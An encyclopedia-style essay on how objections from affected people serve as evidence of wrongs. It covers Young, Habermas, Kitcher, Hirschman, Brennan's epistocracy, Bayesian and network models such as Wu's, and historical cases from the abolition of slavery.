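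Young also doubted that a person could become impartial on his own, because he can't tell whether he still holds the assumptions of his own position. People in other positions can point them out. She cited Jennifer Hochschild's review of surveys, which showed that people often misperceive social facts, and that people of the same class, race or gender tend to misperceive them in similar ways. If so, Harding's point about shared assumptions applies to political discussion as well as to research.

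Young expected two benefits from including everyone. First, speakers who have to persuade strangers can't just say they want something. They have to claim that it is fair, and others can test that claim. Second, the public learns more about how its arrangements work. In an example Young took from the philosopher Susan Wendell, people with disabilities describe how buildings and expectations about how to do a job are biased against them, and everyone learns to see the environment differently.

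Young rejected the view, which she attributed to some standpoint theorists, that disadvantaged people are "epistemically privileged". She wrote that they too can exaggerate a problem, misunderstand its causes or blame the wrong people, and that discussion with others can correct them. She did not claim that discussion would always produce agreement. An employer and a worker may understand each other perfectly and still disagree about wages, because higher wages can mean lower profits. However, Young's case rests more on plausible reasoning than on measurement, and some real discussions probably just give confident speakers another chance to prevail.

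### Actual and imagined agreement

Young and Dewey thought that talking to the people affected leads to better judgments. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher, went further and made their agreement part of what it means for a moral rule to be valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, the early version of his principle is that a norm is valid only if it meets, or could meet, with the approval of all affected as participants in a practical discourse. By a discourse he meant a discussion in which people give reasons to convince each other. Under a second principle, they have to approve the consequences that everyone's following the rule would have for each person's interests.

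Immanuel Kant asked each person to test whether he could will his own rule as a law for everyone, whereas Habermas wanted people to submit the rule to everyone else. In *Morality and Ethical Life* (1988), Habermas contrasted this procedure with two ways of imagining other people's positions. The social psychologist George Herbert Mead proposed ideal role-taking, in which a person mentally takes the place of everyone a plan would affect. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed the original position, in which imagined people choose the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own class, race and talents. Because nobody can favour himself, the choice should be fair.

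Habermas objected that one person can carry out either procedure alone. In the original position, the parties all have the same information and reason in the same way, so any one of them can stand for the rest. The objection, as Thomas McCarthy puts it in his introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), is that arguments in the theoretician's mind "are no substitute for real discourse".

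Rawls himself overlooked an inequality that his method could address once someone had raised it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described the parties in the original position as heads of families and assumed that the family was just. Susan Moller Okin objected in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that this left out the division of paid and unpaid work between husbands and wives, one of the largest inequalities in most people's lives. Yet she also thought the original position could be a powerful tool for criticising that division, provided the parties didn't know their sex.

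McCarthy adds in Rawls's defence that the original position was never meant to depict how moral people reason. The Spanish philosopher José Rubio Carracedo, in *«Posición original» y «acción comunicativa»*, also finds Habermas's criticism somewhat exaggerated. Rawls's device can work well for removing bias from how people use what they know, but it can't supply facts they lack about other people's lives.

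### What a real conversation adds

Most obviously, hearing the people affected can reveal objections that nobody foresaw, such as Nick's complaint about the boiled egg. Someone who only imagines their objections has to rely on what he already knows about them.

The people affected can also correct the description of what is happening to them. Nobody can judge whether a rule is acceptable to all without knowing what it does. An official who knew only that Carmita Wood had left for personal reasons could have conscientiously imagined himself in her place and still thought it fair to refuse her claim. Wood could have given him the different description he needed if he had made it easier for her to speak.

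Finally, real people can refuse to agree. Habermas thought that agreement in a discourse depends on each person's inalienable right to say yes or no, and that without this right consent is "merely factual". A real person can go on saying no after everyone else thinks they have answered her, whereas an imagined person stops objecting when the person imagining her runs out of objections. The real person may be wrong, but her refusal keeps the question open. This argument also bears on using AI systems as stand-ins for affected people.

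To take part in deliberation, people have to know something about their own interests and be able to put it into words. A chapter in *Deepening Democracy*, a collection on participatory government, argues that self-interest should have a larger place in deliberation because participants can't work out a just solution to many of their conflicts without a fairly accurate idea of their own narrow self-interest. A chair who treats talk of self-interest as bad manners would defeat much of the meeting's purpose.

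Habermas's stronger claim, that agreement makes a rule valid, faces objections. Christopher McMahon argues that if only a joint judgment counts, nobody has a reason to judge the rule before the others do. Also, once one person breaks the rule, it no longer has everyone's agreement, so nobody can criticise him for breaking it. Almost nobody thinks that Habermas succeeded in deriving his principle from the rules of argument. He also had to let participants speak for absent people, since no conversation can include everyone a rule affects, some of whom are not yet born. In the extreme case, two people imagine what everyone else would say, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly differs from one person reasoning alone.

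These objections are weaker against the idea that real conversation reveals mistakes. Two people affected by a rule can still surprise each other when they talk, even though they have to guess about everyone else. The benefit shrinks as they have to guess about more people, and may eventually be negligible.

Real conversations also rarely meet Habermas's conditions, one of which is that nobody uses pressure to stop a participant from questioning a claim or expressing a need. A cleaner who says in front of her manager that she is happy with the new rota may be pretending for his benefit, as servants did for their employers, so her agreement is weaker evidence than an objection would be.

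Requiring people to argue may exclude some of them. According to *Key Thinker*, a textbook profile of Young from Oxford University Press, she criticised Habermas for concentrating on reason and impartiality and neglecting emotion and storytelling. That neglect would affect people in Wood's position, who have a story to tell but no general term for the wrong.

### Kitcher on complaints and silence

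In *Moral Progress* (2021), the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who works in Dewey's tradition, builds a method of moral inquiry around complaints. He thinks a society makes progress by solving its problems rather than by getting closer to a perfect moral code, much as medicine can improve without a picture of perfect health. Inquiry starts when someone complains about an existing practice. Other people then have to find out whether the complaint is justified. They do this by approximating an ideal conversation that includes representatives of everyone affected, and whose participants use the best available information and care enough about one another to look for a result they can all live with.

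Under Kitcher's method, a complaint can be worth investigating even if it turns out to be wrong, so he doesn't have to choose between deferring to affected people and ignoring them. He thinks the main obstacle in the past was exclusion, since people with good reason to complain had nobody who would listen to them or even count them as part of the conversation. The fairly clear remedy, at least in principle, is to include them and listen to their complaints.

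A harder problem is silence from people who have adapted to a restricted role, as many women did when they sincerely embraced the domestic ideal. Kitcher calls this false consciousness, and he wants a society to look for it by examining the ideals of life it offers different groups, even when a group's members are content with theirs.

Somebody else then has to raise the complaint for them, which brings back the danger Tilton and Toole warned about, of explaining away anyone who disagrees. Kitcher's method partly guards against this by requiring that the conversation include the contented people themselves, who can say that the critics have misunderstood their lives. But if reformers merely estimate what well-informed women would say, without holding the conversation, they lose this protection and are back to imagining the other side.

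### Hirschman on leaving and complaining

Kitcher says more about who should take part in the conversation than about why powerful people would join it. The economist Albert Hirschman had looked at part of this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how firms, organisations and states learn that they are getting worse. Dissatisfied customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. An organisation that people leave loses money or members but may not know why. Complaints explain what is wrong, but they take effort, and the organisation can ignore them.

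Managers are more likely to listen to a complaint if they think the person might otherwise leave. Hirschman therefore thought that the threat of exit makes voice more effective. People can also leave temporarily, as in a boycott, where customers withdraw and promise to come back when the firm changes its ways. Workers do much the same when they strike, and Mill's strikers could do this even though they had no one to speak for them in Parliament.

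Actual exit can have the opposite effect. Hirschman began with the Nigerian railways, which kept giving bad service even as they lost business to lorries. The shippers who cared most about good service would have complained loudest, but they had moved to the roads. Managers heard little from the customers who stayed, and losing the others put little pressure on them because the state covered the railways' losses. Hirschman thought loyalty could help by keeping people who could leave around long enough to complain.

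Someone who can leave also finds it safer to speak. In Khader's example, a woman eats after her husband because she depends on him for a home. She could raise the matter more easily if she had somewhere else to live. The people harmed by some real wrongs therefore don't object until they have an alternative.

The power to leave does not make an objection more likely to be correct. A rich man who threatens to move abroad over a tax gets a hearing because of his money, whatever the merits of the tax. The people with the most to object to are often those who can't leave, such as prisoners, and a government that listened only to threats to leave would hear least from them. They need leverage that does not depend on leaving, such as a vote, a right of appeal or an outside inspector who has to investigate what they report.

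### Speaking for other people

Most people affected by a law will never speak where it is made, so someone else has to speak for them. The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke held that a representative could speak for people who had not elected him, if he shared their interests and sympathised with their feelings. He called this virtual representation. In 1782 he asked whether Warwick, which had members of Parliament, was any richer or freer than Birmingham, which had none.

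Burke did not think virtual representation would work for everyone. He ridiculed the idea that it could reach the American colonists across an ocean, and in 1792, writing about the Catholics of Ireland, he said it could not last without some basis in actual representation. Parliament as Mill described it is a good example of how virtual representation fails, because its members sympathised with working people and still found the strikers' view absurd.

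The political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women? A Contingent "Yes"* (1999) that it matters more in some situations than in others whether elected representatives have lived as their constituents do. When an issue has been on the agenda for a long time, voters can judge candidates by their promises, and a candidate's background matters less. Voters can't do this for issues that nobody has yet raised in an election, so representatives have to improvise, and those who share their constituents' experience are more likely to react as they would. Shared experience also helps when a history of mistrust keeps constituents from talking frankly to a representative from the dominant group.

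Mansbridge gives an example from the United States Senate in 1993. Senator Jesse Helms wanted to renew a design patent for the emblem of the United Daughters of the Confederacy, which included the Confederate flag. Few senators saw an issue to discuss, and most sided with him in a first vote. Carol Moseley Braun, the only Black senator, objected angrily and threatened to hold up business for as long as it took. The Senate then reversed itself by a wide margin in a second vote.

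No party had campaigned on emblem patents, and the other senators had been willing to let the matter through. One senator noticed what the others had not, and her power to obstruct gave them a reason to hear her out. Mansbridge's argument is strongest for issues that have not yet come up. Unnoticed moral errors, which most need detecting, are almost by definition issues of this kind.

Young acknowledges that choosing representatives by group membership can suggest that all members of the group are alike, when they usually disagree widely about politics. Several representatives from different parts of a group are better than one for bringing in information. Having several would also reduce elite capture, though probably not eliminate it.

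### Could outcomes data replace votes?

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that most voters know too little to vote well, because a single vote almost never changes the result and so gives them little reason to learn. He thinks that people have a right to competent political decisions, and he defends forms of epistocracy, in which political power depends partly on knowledge.

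Epistocrats can accept nearly everything Dewey said about the shoe. They can agree that an unemployed man knows he is worse off, but add that he may blame foreign competition when a machine replaced him, and then vote for a tariff that makes things worse. A government that already has data on employment, income and health does not need his vote to see that he is worse off.

There is some evidence that voters misplace blame. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that beach communities in New Jersey turned against President Woodrow Wilson in 1916 because of shark attacks that summer. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined this result in 2018 and found little support for it. Still, people often get the causes of their troubles wrong, and Young said as much about disadvantaged people.

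Data can also reveal wrongs that the victims can't see. Lilly Ledbetter worked at a Goodyear tyre factory in Alabama for nearly two decades before she learned from an anonymous note that men in the same job earned more. Her daily experience hadn't shown her the gap, but anyone with the payroll could have found it quickly.

But someone has to decide what to measure. Before women had the concept of sexual harassment, no agency could have counted cases of it, and Wood would have appeared in the employment figures as a voluntary resignation. National income accounts still leave out most unpaid housework. Good data are probably better than testimony at showing how common a recognised harm is and what causes it, but they are much worse at revealing a harm that nobody has thought to record. Objections are one of the main ways people learn what to record.

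Brennan offers a more sophisticated replacement for ordinary voting, which he calls government by simulated oracle. Citizens would state their political preferences, answer questions about their circumstances, and take a test of basic political knowledge. Statisticians would then estimate what the public would want if it were well informed but had the same mix of races, classes and sexes. A group would not lose influence just because few of its members did well on the test, which answers part of the usual worry that epistocracy would underrepresent poor people and minorities.

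The method still depends on the survey including the right questions, so it can miss an unforeseen objection for the same reason that Mead's role-taking can. It also assumes that the well-informed members of a group differ from the others mainly in what they know. If they are also richer, or have had an easier life in ways the survey does not record, the estimate will replace the views of the worst-off members with those of the best-off. The philosopher David Estlund raises a similar doubt about giving more power to educated people in general, who may share biases that nobody has yet identified and that cancel out the benefit of their knowledge.

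Votes are a poor way to detect wrongs because a ballot shows which candidate someone prefers, not what is hurting her. An epistocrat who took away votes but kept complaints, petitions, strikes and a free press would therefore lose less information than one might think. He would mainly lose the pressure on officials to use it. Mill's well-meaning Parliament had ways of finding out what strikers thought, but no strikers could vote its members out.

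Later in the same book, Mill tried to keep this protection while giving knowledge more weight. He proposed that nearly every adult should have at least one vote, with extra votes for people with more education or more demanding work. He would have denied the vote to people who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, and to those on poor relief. The last exclusion is hard to reconcile with his own argument, since it would have silenced the people whose interests Parliament was most likely to overlook.

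The information argument therefore supports giving everyone a way to object that officials can neither close off nor safely ignore. It does not justify equal votes for everyone, which people have to defend on other grounds, such as fairness. An epistocracy could protect everyone's ability to object if the people with the fewest votes still had enough of them, or enough other leverage, that officials could not safely ignore them. Brennan's critics doubt that they would, and since no modern state has tried his proposals, there is not much evidence either way.

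## Formal models of objections as evidence

What an official should conclude from an objection depends on how often people object when something is wrong and how often they object when nothing is wrong. Simple arithmetic shows how the two rates combine. Philosophers and economists have also built larger models in which people decide whether to speak and whom to believe.

### A worked example with invented numbers

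Suppose an authority runs 1,000 arrangements, and 100 of them are wrong. The people affected object to 80% of the wrong arrangements (their hit rate) and 20% of the acceptable ones (their false-alarm rate).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 arrangements are wrong, and the people affected object to 80 of the wrong ones and 180 of the acceptable ones. Since 80 of the 260 arrangements they object to are wrong, an objection raises the probability of a wrong from 10% to about 31%. Of the 740 they don't object to, 20 are wrong, so silence lowers the probability to about 3%.

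Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, gives the same answer more quickly. Before the official hears anything, the odds that an arrangement is wrong are 1 to 9. An objection is four times as likely if the arrangement is wrong as if it is not, so the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 4 in 13.

More than two-thirds of the objections in the example concern acceptable arrangements, even though the people affected are fairly good detectors. An official who reversed every arrangement that drew an objection would undo 180 acceptable ones to correct 80 wrong ones. If she investigated each objection first, she would find a wrong in almost one case in three, compared with one in ten if she picked arrangements at random. This supports Kitcher's idea that a complaint should start an inquiry.

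Now suppose intimidation cuts both rates to a quarter of what they were. People object to 20 of the wrong arrangements (20%) and 45 of the acceptable ones (5%), for a total of 65 objections. They keep quiet about the other 935 arrangements, 80 of which are wrong.

| | Wrong among those objected to | Wrong among those not objected to |
|---|---|---|
| People speak freely | 80 of 260 (31%) | 20 of 740 (3%) |
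| Intimidation | 20 of 65 (31%) | 80 of 935 (9%) |

Each objection is still as good a sign of a wrong as before, but silence now leaves the probability of a wrong at about 9%, close to the 10% the official would have assumed without asking anyone. Suppression therefore removes the information in silence before the information in objections. An official who doesn't know about the intimidation will probably misread the silence, because she receives a quarter as many complaints and may take the drop for good news. Other things that keep people quiet, such as adapted wishes or the shame that Carmita Wood felt, have the same effect if they reduce justified and unjustified objections in the same proportion.

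### When fear also changes what an objection means

Intimidation may not reduce both kinds of objection equally. If managers threaten only the people who could expose real wrongs, the hit rate might fall to 20% while the false-alarm rate stays at 20%. An objection then leaves the probability of a wrong at 10%, so the official learns nothing from it. But if speaking up becomes risky and people with trivial complaints drop out first, the hit rate might fall to 40% and the false-alarm rate to 2%. In that case 40 of every 58 objections, or 69%, would concern real wrongs, which may be why people tend to take whistleblowers seriously.

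How authorities respond to complaints also affects whether they receive any. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel (2013), in *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing*, model an inspector who relies on an insider to report a corrupt official. The official can threaten to punish the insider if the inspector intervenes. If the inspector intervenes only after a report, the official can infer from any intervention that the insider has talked, which makes the threat effective. The insider then keeps quiet, a result Chassang and Padró i Miquel call silent corruption.

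They propose making interventions less revealing about who complained. An inspector might visit some offices that nobody has complained about and let some complaints go. The drawback is that she sometimes has to ignore a complaint she believes. In a 2014 version of the paper, they suggest getting people to complain first and only then stepping up enforcement, without letting interventions reveal more about who complained.

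Harry Pei and Bruno Strulovici (2020) reach a more pessimistic result in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*. In their model, someone can commit several offences, and the witnesses risk retaliation. If a court adds up the accusations to decide whether the accused committed at least one offence, and the punishment is severe, the witnesses' reports can end up carrying almost no information. Many weak complaints may therefore not add up to strong evidence. The result applies best to wrongs that someone commits deliberately and wants to hide. It has less bearing on a kerb that keeps wheelchair users off the pavement, for example, because usually nobody is trying to stop them from complaining.

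### A proxy trained on past objections

An authority might try to avoid these problems by replacing complaints with a proxy, software trained on past objections to predict what people would object to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 wrongs are of kinds that people have objected to before, and 20 are new. The affected people notice 80% of each kind, or 64 familiar wrongs and 16 new ones, for a total of 80. The proxy detects 75% of the familiar wrongs and 10% of the new ones, or 60 and 2, for a total of 62.

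A test on past cases would rate the two almost equal, at 75% and 80%, and the authority might reasonably accept the difference in return for a cheaper service that nobody can intimidate. But past cases include only wrongs that someone has already objected to, so the test doesn't measure how well the proxy detects new ones. Once the authority adopts the proxy, 38 of every 100 wrongs will go unnoticed instead of 20, and 18 of those 38 will be new.

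This result depends heavily on the assumption that the proxy catches only 10% of new wrongs. New wrongs often resemble old ones, and a proxy that caught half of the new ones would find 70 wrongs in all. How well real software does, including the language models researchers have begun to test, is an empirical question. The proxy could also do better than people who are afraid to speak. Under the intimidation in the worked example, the affected group would catch only 20 wrongs in 100, while a proxy trained on complaints from before the intimidation would still catch 62. If the authority had trained it on complaints made under intimidation, it would probably have learned to predict that people would not complain.

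The gap would probably widen over time. If half the wrongs were new, the affected people would still catch 80, but the proxy would catch only about 43. An authority that had stopped taking complaints would also have no records of the new wrongs to retrain the proxy on.

### Wu's model of a group that nobody listens to

Philosophers have studied a more general version of this trap, in which people stop trying something and so never find out that it was better than they thought. They usually model it as a two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between two arms of a slot machine. Jingyi Wu used such a model in *Epistemic advantage on the margin* (2022) to ask whether a group could learn more because others ignore it.

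Wu's illustration is a consultant, Hana, who wants to explain why a company hired someone from a particular social group. The familiar explanation is that he was the best candidate, which fits about half of similar cases. A newer one is that the hiring process was biased against everyone else, and nobody knows yet whether this explanation does better or worse. The model works as follows:

1. Option A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows this. Option B really succeeds more often, say 60% of the time, but people know only that its rate is either 60% or 40%.
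2. Each person starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better.
3. In every round, people who think B is probably better try it a fixed number of times, and the others try A.
4. People then share their results and revise their confidence by Bayes' rule. Members of the dominant group use only results from their own group, while members of the marginalized group use everyone's.

Nobody learns anything from A's results, because everyone already knows its success rate. A person who is 70% confident in B and sees it succeed once becomes 78% confident. If it had failed three times in a row instead, her confidence would have fallen to about 41%, and she would have switched to A. After that, she could learn more about B only from people who were still trying it and whose results she used.

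A run can end with everyone confident that B is better, with everyone having given up on B, or in polarization, where the marginalized group has learned that B is better and the dominant group has given up on it. The opposite split can't last, because the marginalized group would keep learning from the dominant group's results.

Wu simulated communities of 3, 6, 12 and 18 people, in which the marginalized group made up between a sixth and two-thirds of each community. Option B's success rate ranged from 51% to 80%, and people tried their chosen option 1, 5, 10 or 20 times a round. She ran each combination of these settings 10,000 times and compared it with a community in which everyone used everyone's results.

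In every setting, the marginalized group found the truth more often and faster than the dominant group, and it chose the better option more often along the way. The advantage in accuracy follows partly from how Wu set up the model, in which the marginalized group ends up right whenever the dominant group does, and sometimes when the dominant group does not.

More surprisingly, the marginalized group also found the truth more often than people in the community where nobody ignored anyone, although both had the same amount of evidence. When early results for B happen to be bad, people who share everything may all give up on it. In the unjust community, the dominant group doesn't hear the marginalized group's bad results, so some dominant members may keep trying B for longer. The marginalized group sees their later results and can change its mind. Its advantage over the community that shared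 everything held except in easy problems, which communities solved in about three rounds or fewer.

The injustice still made the dominant group, and the community as a whole, less likely to find the truth, and it also slowed the community down. Wu stresses that her result is no reason to ignore anyone.

Wu also varied who was in contact with whom. When people had more contacts within their own group, as they often do in real life, the marginalized group still found the truth more often. But if its members had only as many contacts as members of the dominant group, they were usually slower. In runs that ended in polarization, they took two to five times as many rounds.

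In another version, the dominant group discounted the marginalized group's results instead of ignoring them. Wu adapted this method from Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall's *Scientific Polarization* (2017), in which people give less weight to evidence they don't fully trust. Both groups then always reached the same conclusion eventually. The marginalized group reached it sooner, but it no longer did reliably better than a community without the injustice. Wu points out that the marginalized group would find the truth more often if it stopped sharing its results, which gives it a reason to withhold them, though the community as a whole would then do worse. People may therefore stop objecting because they expect not to be believed, even if nobody has threatened them.

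### What the network models leave out

In Wu's model, a group gains an advantage by listening to more people than listen to it. Being wronged has no other effect, since both groups face the same problem and a trial of B gives everyone the same kind of result. Wu acknowledges that the model leaves out the different realities the two groups may live in. She also observes that company scientists who read academic research and keep their own findings secret would have the same advantage, as would a dominant group that used marginalized people's evidence and withheld its own. The model is therefore a poor guide to whether people notice the harm an arrangement does to them. It is better suited to finding the cause of a known outcome, as in Hana's case, where everyone knows whom the company hired and the question is why.

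The evidence in the model is also much simpler than an objection. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) describes what people exchange in such models as "at least a very limited notion of 'argument'". A result from option B is either a success or a failure. Nobody in Wu's model misreports a result or says why B failed. Nor does anyone point out, as objectors often do, that the community should have been testing a third option.

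Kevin Zollman, the philosopher who introduced models of this kind to the philosophy of science, calls Wu's result a "proof-of-possibility" in a reply to *Modeling Injustice in Epistemic Networks*, her summary for the Brains Blog. He thinks that many real cases fit the model, but that it doesn't apply when a marginalized group lacks access to the dominant group's evidence, as may happen to people shut out of education. Wu claims only to have found one set of conditions under which marginalized groups know better. Her simulations show that being ignored could help a group learn, but not how often it does. Measuring that would require finding real communities where one group ignores another and checking who was right.

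Another reason for caution is that a different assumption about prejudice can reverse the result. *Credibility Excess as an Epistemic Injustice* models a community in which everyone hears all the reports, some of them mistaken, but members of the dominant group trust one another's reports too much. They overreact to these reports, so when the community does find the truth, they become confident of it sooner than the marginalized group does. The community also finds the truth less often. Which group has the advantage therefore depends partly on whether the dominant group ignores outsiders or overrates its own members, and many real groups probably do both.

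These models also bear on consciousness-raising groups. If eleven people each have a 60% chance of being right about what is good for them, and they are right or wrong independently, a majority of them will be right about 75% of the time. The majority has this advantage only if the same thing is good for all of them. Kai Spiekermann's *Epistemic Network Injustice* (2020) models 70 ordinary voters and 30 members of an elite with opposite interests. All of them ask their contacts before they vote and sometimes drop a contact. Ordinary voters can find the right people to ask, but Spiekermann gives reasons to expect the elite to do so more easily, because they have more time and money and tend to know one another already. Wood found the people she needed in the women's movement and might not have found them at work.

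### Why a listener might decline free evidence

The official in the worked example revises her estimate whenever she hears an objection. Real officials sometimes avoid hearing objections, and they may do so without disliking the people who object. David Kinney and Liam Kofi Bright offer one explanation in *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* (2021). They start from a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which implies that people who maximize their expected gains should never turn down free information.

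In their example, John, a white man, needs to take a train, and a ticket costs $50. He could borrow his roommate's pass for free, but he would be fined $250 if an inspector looked at it closely. John thinks there is a 20% chance that inspectors are biased in favour of white passengers, in which case they would look closely at his pass only 10% of the time. Otherwise they would do so 50% of the time. His overall chance of a close look is 42%, so borrowing the pass would cost him $105 on average, and he buys a ticket.

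Suppose John can find out whether the inspectors are biased. If they are, borrowing the pass costs $25 on average, and he will borrow it. If they aren't, he will buy a ticket. His average cost is then 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $25 = $45. The information saves him $5 on average, so he should be willing to pay up to that much for it.

The answer changes if John dislikes risk in the way the philosopher Lara Buchak has described. On her theory, a person can rationally start from the worst outcome and add each improvement, but give less weight than usual to the chance of getting it. Kinney and Bright assume that John squares the probabilities. If he finds out about the inspectors, he has a 98% chance of losing no more than $50, which is $200 better than the fine, and an 18% chance of losing nothing, which is another $50 better. The value of finding out is then:

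−$250 + (0.98² × $200) + (0.18² × $50) = −$56.30

Buying a ticket without finding out costs John exactly $50, so he would pay up to $6.30 to stay ignorant. He is afraid he will learn of the bias, borrow the pass and then be one of the unlucky 10%.

Kinney and Bright contrast him with Kelly, a person of colour with the same attitude to risk. She would buy a ticket whether or not the inspectors favour white passengers. Learning about the bias therefore can't tempt her into a gamble, and she has no reason to avoid finding out. Kinney and Bright conclude that campaigns to inform privileged people about inequality may achieve less than their organisers hope, and recommend changing the unequal arrangements directly.

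Xin Hui Yong (2024), in *Risk, Rationality and (Information) Resistance*, shows how easily this result disappears. Yong applies the same numbers to a case where John must decide whether to step in when one passenger racially abuses another. If John is only slightly averse to risk, raising probabilities to the power of 1.1 instead of 2, finding out is worth −46.8 to him, compared with −50 for not finding out. He also wants the information if he thinks there is only a 50% chance that he will ever need it. People who read about discrimination at home are usually in this position because they have no particular decision in mind. Yong therefore thinks that educating privileged people is less hopeless than Kinney and Bright suggest. The calculation seems to support this, at least for information that reaches people well before they have to act on it.

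Kinney and Bright admit that guilt or shame keeps many people from learning about their advantages, and argue only that removing these feelings might not be enough. They call their account a "merely possible explanation" and say what evidence it needs. Researchers would have to show in experiments that people turn down free information to avoid being drawn into riskier choices, and also show that privileged people overestimate their chances of getting into trouble, as John does when he thinks the inspectors are probably unbiased. Criminologists have found that people who have never broken the law tend to overestimate the chance of punishment, but Kinney and Bright knew of no study testing whether members of elite groups do so more than others.

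## Historical cases in which the people harmed objected first

Simulations like Wu's can't show how often real objectors are right, so philosophers have also turned to history, most often to the abolition of slavery. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave one of the fullest accounts of abolition as a case of moral learning, mainly in lectures and papers from 2014 to 2016. She argues that debate among free white people did little to correct slavery's defenders, and that the resistance and demands of enslaved and freed people did much more.

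Nearly everyone now thinks slavery was wrong. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asked how anyone can know that people learned this, and did not merely change their minds, without assuming that today's beliefs are correct. Her answer, restated in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023), is to look at how the change happened. If people gave up a norm after correcting for a known bias, or after trying a different arrangement and living with the results, there is reason to think the new norm is better. In a podcast interview, the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she compared this with blinding in drug trials, which makes a result more trustworthy but does not guarantee that it is true.

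### How slavery's defenders answered moral argument

White abolitionists used methods of argument that moral philosophers still recommend. In her 2015 paper *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices*, Anderson argues that these methods had almost no effect on the defenders of American slavery.

One objection to slavery was the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would want others to treat them. Richard Furman, a Baptist minister in South Carolina, answered it in 1823. He wrote that a father may want his son to obey him, but that does not oblige him to obey his son. A man may also wish his creditors would forgive his debts without having to forgive everyone who owes him money. On this reading, the rule tells a master to treat his slaves as he could reasonably expect to be treated if he were a slave, which might mean only treating them kindly. But the dispute was about what a slave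 could reasonably expect.

Asking slaveholders to imagine themselves enslaved failed for a similar reason. A slaveholder who thought that Black people could not manage their own lives would imagine being someone who needed a master. He could do the exercise sincerely and end up more confident in that belief.

Reflective equilibrium is John Rawls's name for going back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases, revising both until they fit. This method did not clearly favour the abolitionists either, because they shared many premises with their opponents. Both sides accepted the authority of the Bible, which regulates slavery without forbidding it. Most thought husbands should have authority over their wives, and many white abolitionists also believed Black people were inferior. Someone who started from these premises could reach a consistent view for or against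 slavery.

Bias also affected people who already opposed slavery. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet thought slavery violated universal rights, but he wanted to end it so gradually that most people born into it would have remained slaves for decades. As Tam recounts in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, he imagined that slaves freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly during a gradual transition. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights immediately. Anderson takes the contrast as evidence of bias. Condorcet might have replied that women's votes posed no threat to public order, but that does not explain why he trusted the masters as teachers after describing their crimes. His wife was a learned woman who ran a salon, and he had little contact with enslaved people in the colonies.

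Anderson calls what Condorcet did simulated deliberation. She points out that people often regret choices they considered carefully, because living with them teaches something new. She concludes that thinking through a choice one will never face deserves even less trust.

Argument did change some slave owners. Quakers in the Philadelphia area argued with one another about slavery for much of the eighteenth century, and in 1776 their yearly meeting barred members from holding slaves. But these owners belonged to a small religious body that could expel them, and most did not depend on plantations, so Anderson's claim fits the cotton South better.

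### What resistance showed

Southern writers claimed that slaves were happier than northern wage workers, whose employers dismissed them in bad times. Anderson answers that enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south and ask to become slaves. This is good evidence in the sense used in the last section's worked example, because a steady one-way flow is much more likely if slavery is worse than wage labour. The threat of punishment made the evidence stronger, because people do not usually risk being whipped or sold over a minor preference.

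Anderson also interprets smaller acts as refusals to accept the rules, such as when enslaved people broke tools, left the plantation without a pass, or killed and ate their owners' pigs. That is plausible for many of these acts, but someone may steal a pig because he is hungry. Escape is less ambiguous, and fugitives such as Frederick Douglass, who published his *Narrative* in 1845, explained in print what they had escaped from.

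Slaveholders could explain away even escape. In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright proposed that slaves who ran away had a mental illness, which he called drapetomania. He thought masters would prevent it by treating their slaves properly.

Anderson therefore argues that the oppressed need more than words. She uses "contention" for petitions, boycotts, strikes, disobedience and rebellion, which make it hard for powerful people to carry on as usual. These can both inform the powerful and put pressure on them. According to Tam's summary of her work, slaves in the French Caribbean and the American South escaped, broke tools and defended themselves against their masters' violence, which forced the authorities to notice the abuses. The authorities responded with limited rights, such as Saturday afternoons off and a procedure for complaining about a master.

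Black abolitionists also changed the complaint against slavery. Many white abolitionists objected to slavery mainly because it was cruel and left people destitute, so they offered pity and protection. Black abolitionists said that the goal should be full political and legal rights for people with the same dignity as anyone else. They were therefore explaining what was wrong with slavery as well as objecting to it. Enslaved people's conduct also undermined the claim that they were unfit for freedom, most visibly when nearly 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army during the American Civil War.

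### What freed people wanted from free labour

After emancipation, former slaves and former owners disagreed about what freedom meant. *A New System of Restraint* (Booth 2023) describes how abolitionists, British officials and free Jamaicans agreed that freed people in Jamaica should go on growing crops for export, and that some form of coercion should replace slavery. The law that ended slavery in most British colonies in 1834 made field workers "apprentices" for six years and required them to give their former masters 45 hours of unpaid labour a week.

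Formerly enslaved apprentices in the British Caribbean protested that they had done this work all their lives and did not need to be taught it. British abolitionists campaigned against the apprenticeship scheme, partly by publishing the account of James Williams, an apprentice who described floggings and the treadmill. Williams knew what apprenticeship was like, and the abolitionists used their printers and access to Parliament to publicize it. The scheme ended in 1838, two years early.

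Freed people in several places grew more of their own food, worked shorter hours and spent more time with their families. Many white observers saw exports fall and concluded that Black people were lazy. Anderson points out that the same observers admired independence in white farmers, and that people exhausted by slavery had good reason to rest. Exports did fall, but the observers had already decided that the purpose of freedom was to produce sugar.

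Macmillan's *The Quest for Land* describes how freed people in the American South refused to work in gangs under overseers who whipped them. Many preferred renting land to working for wages, and they went on strike or left the worst employers. According to Digital History's *The Planter's Domain*, sharecropping, in which a family farmed a plot and paid the landlord with part of the crop, was a compromise between planters, who wanted a disciplined workforce, and families, who insisted on directing their own days.

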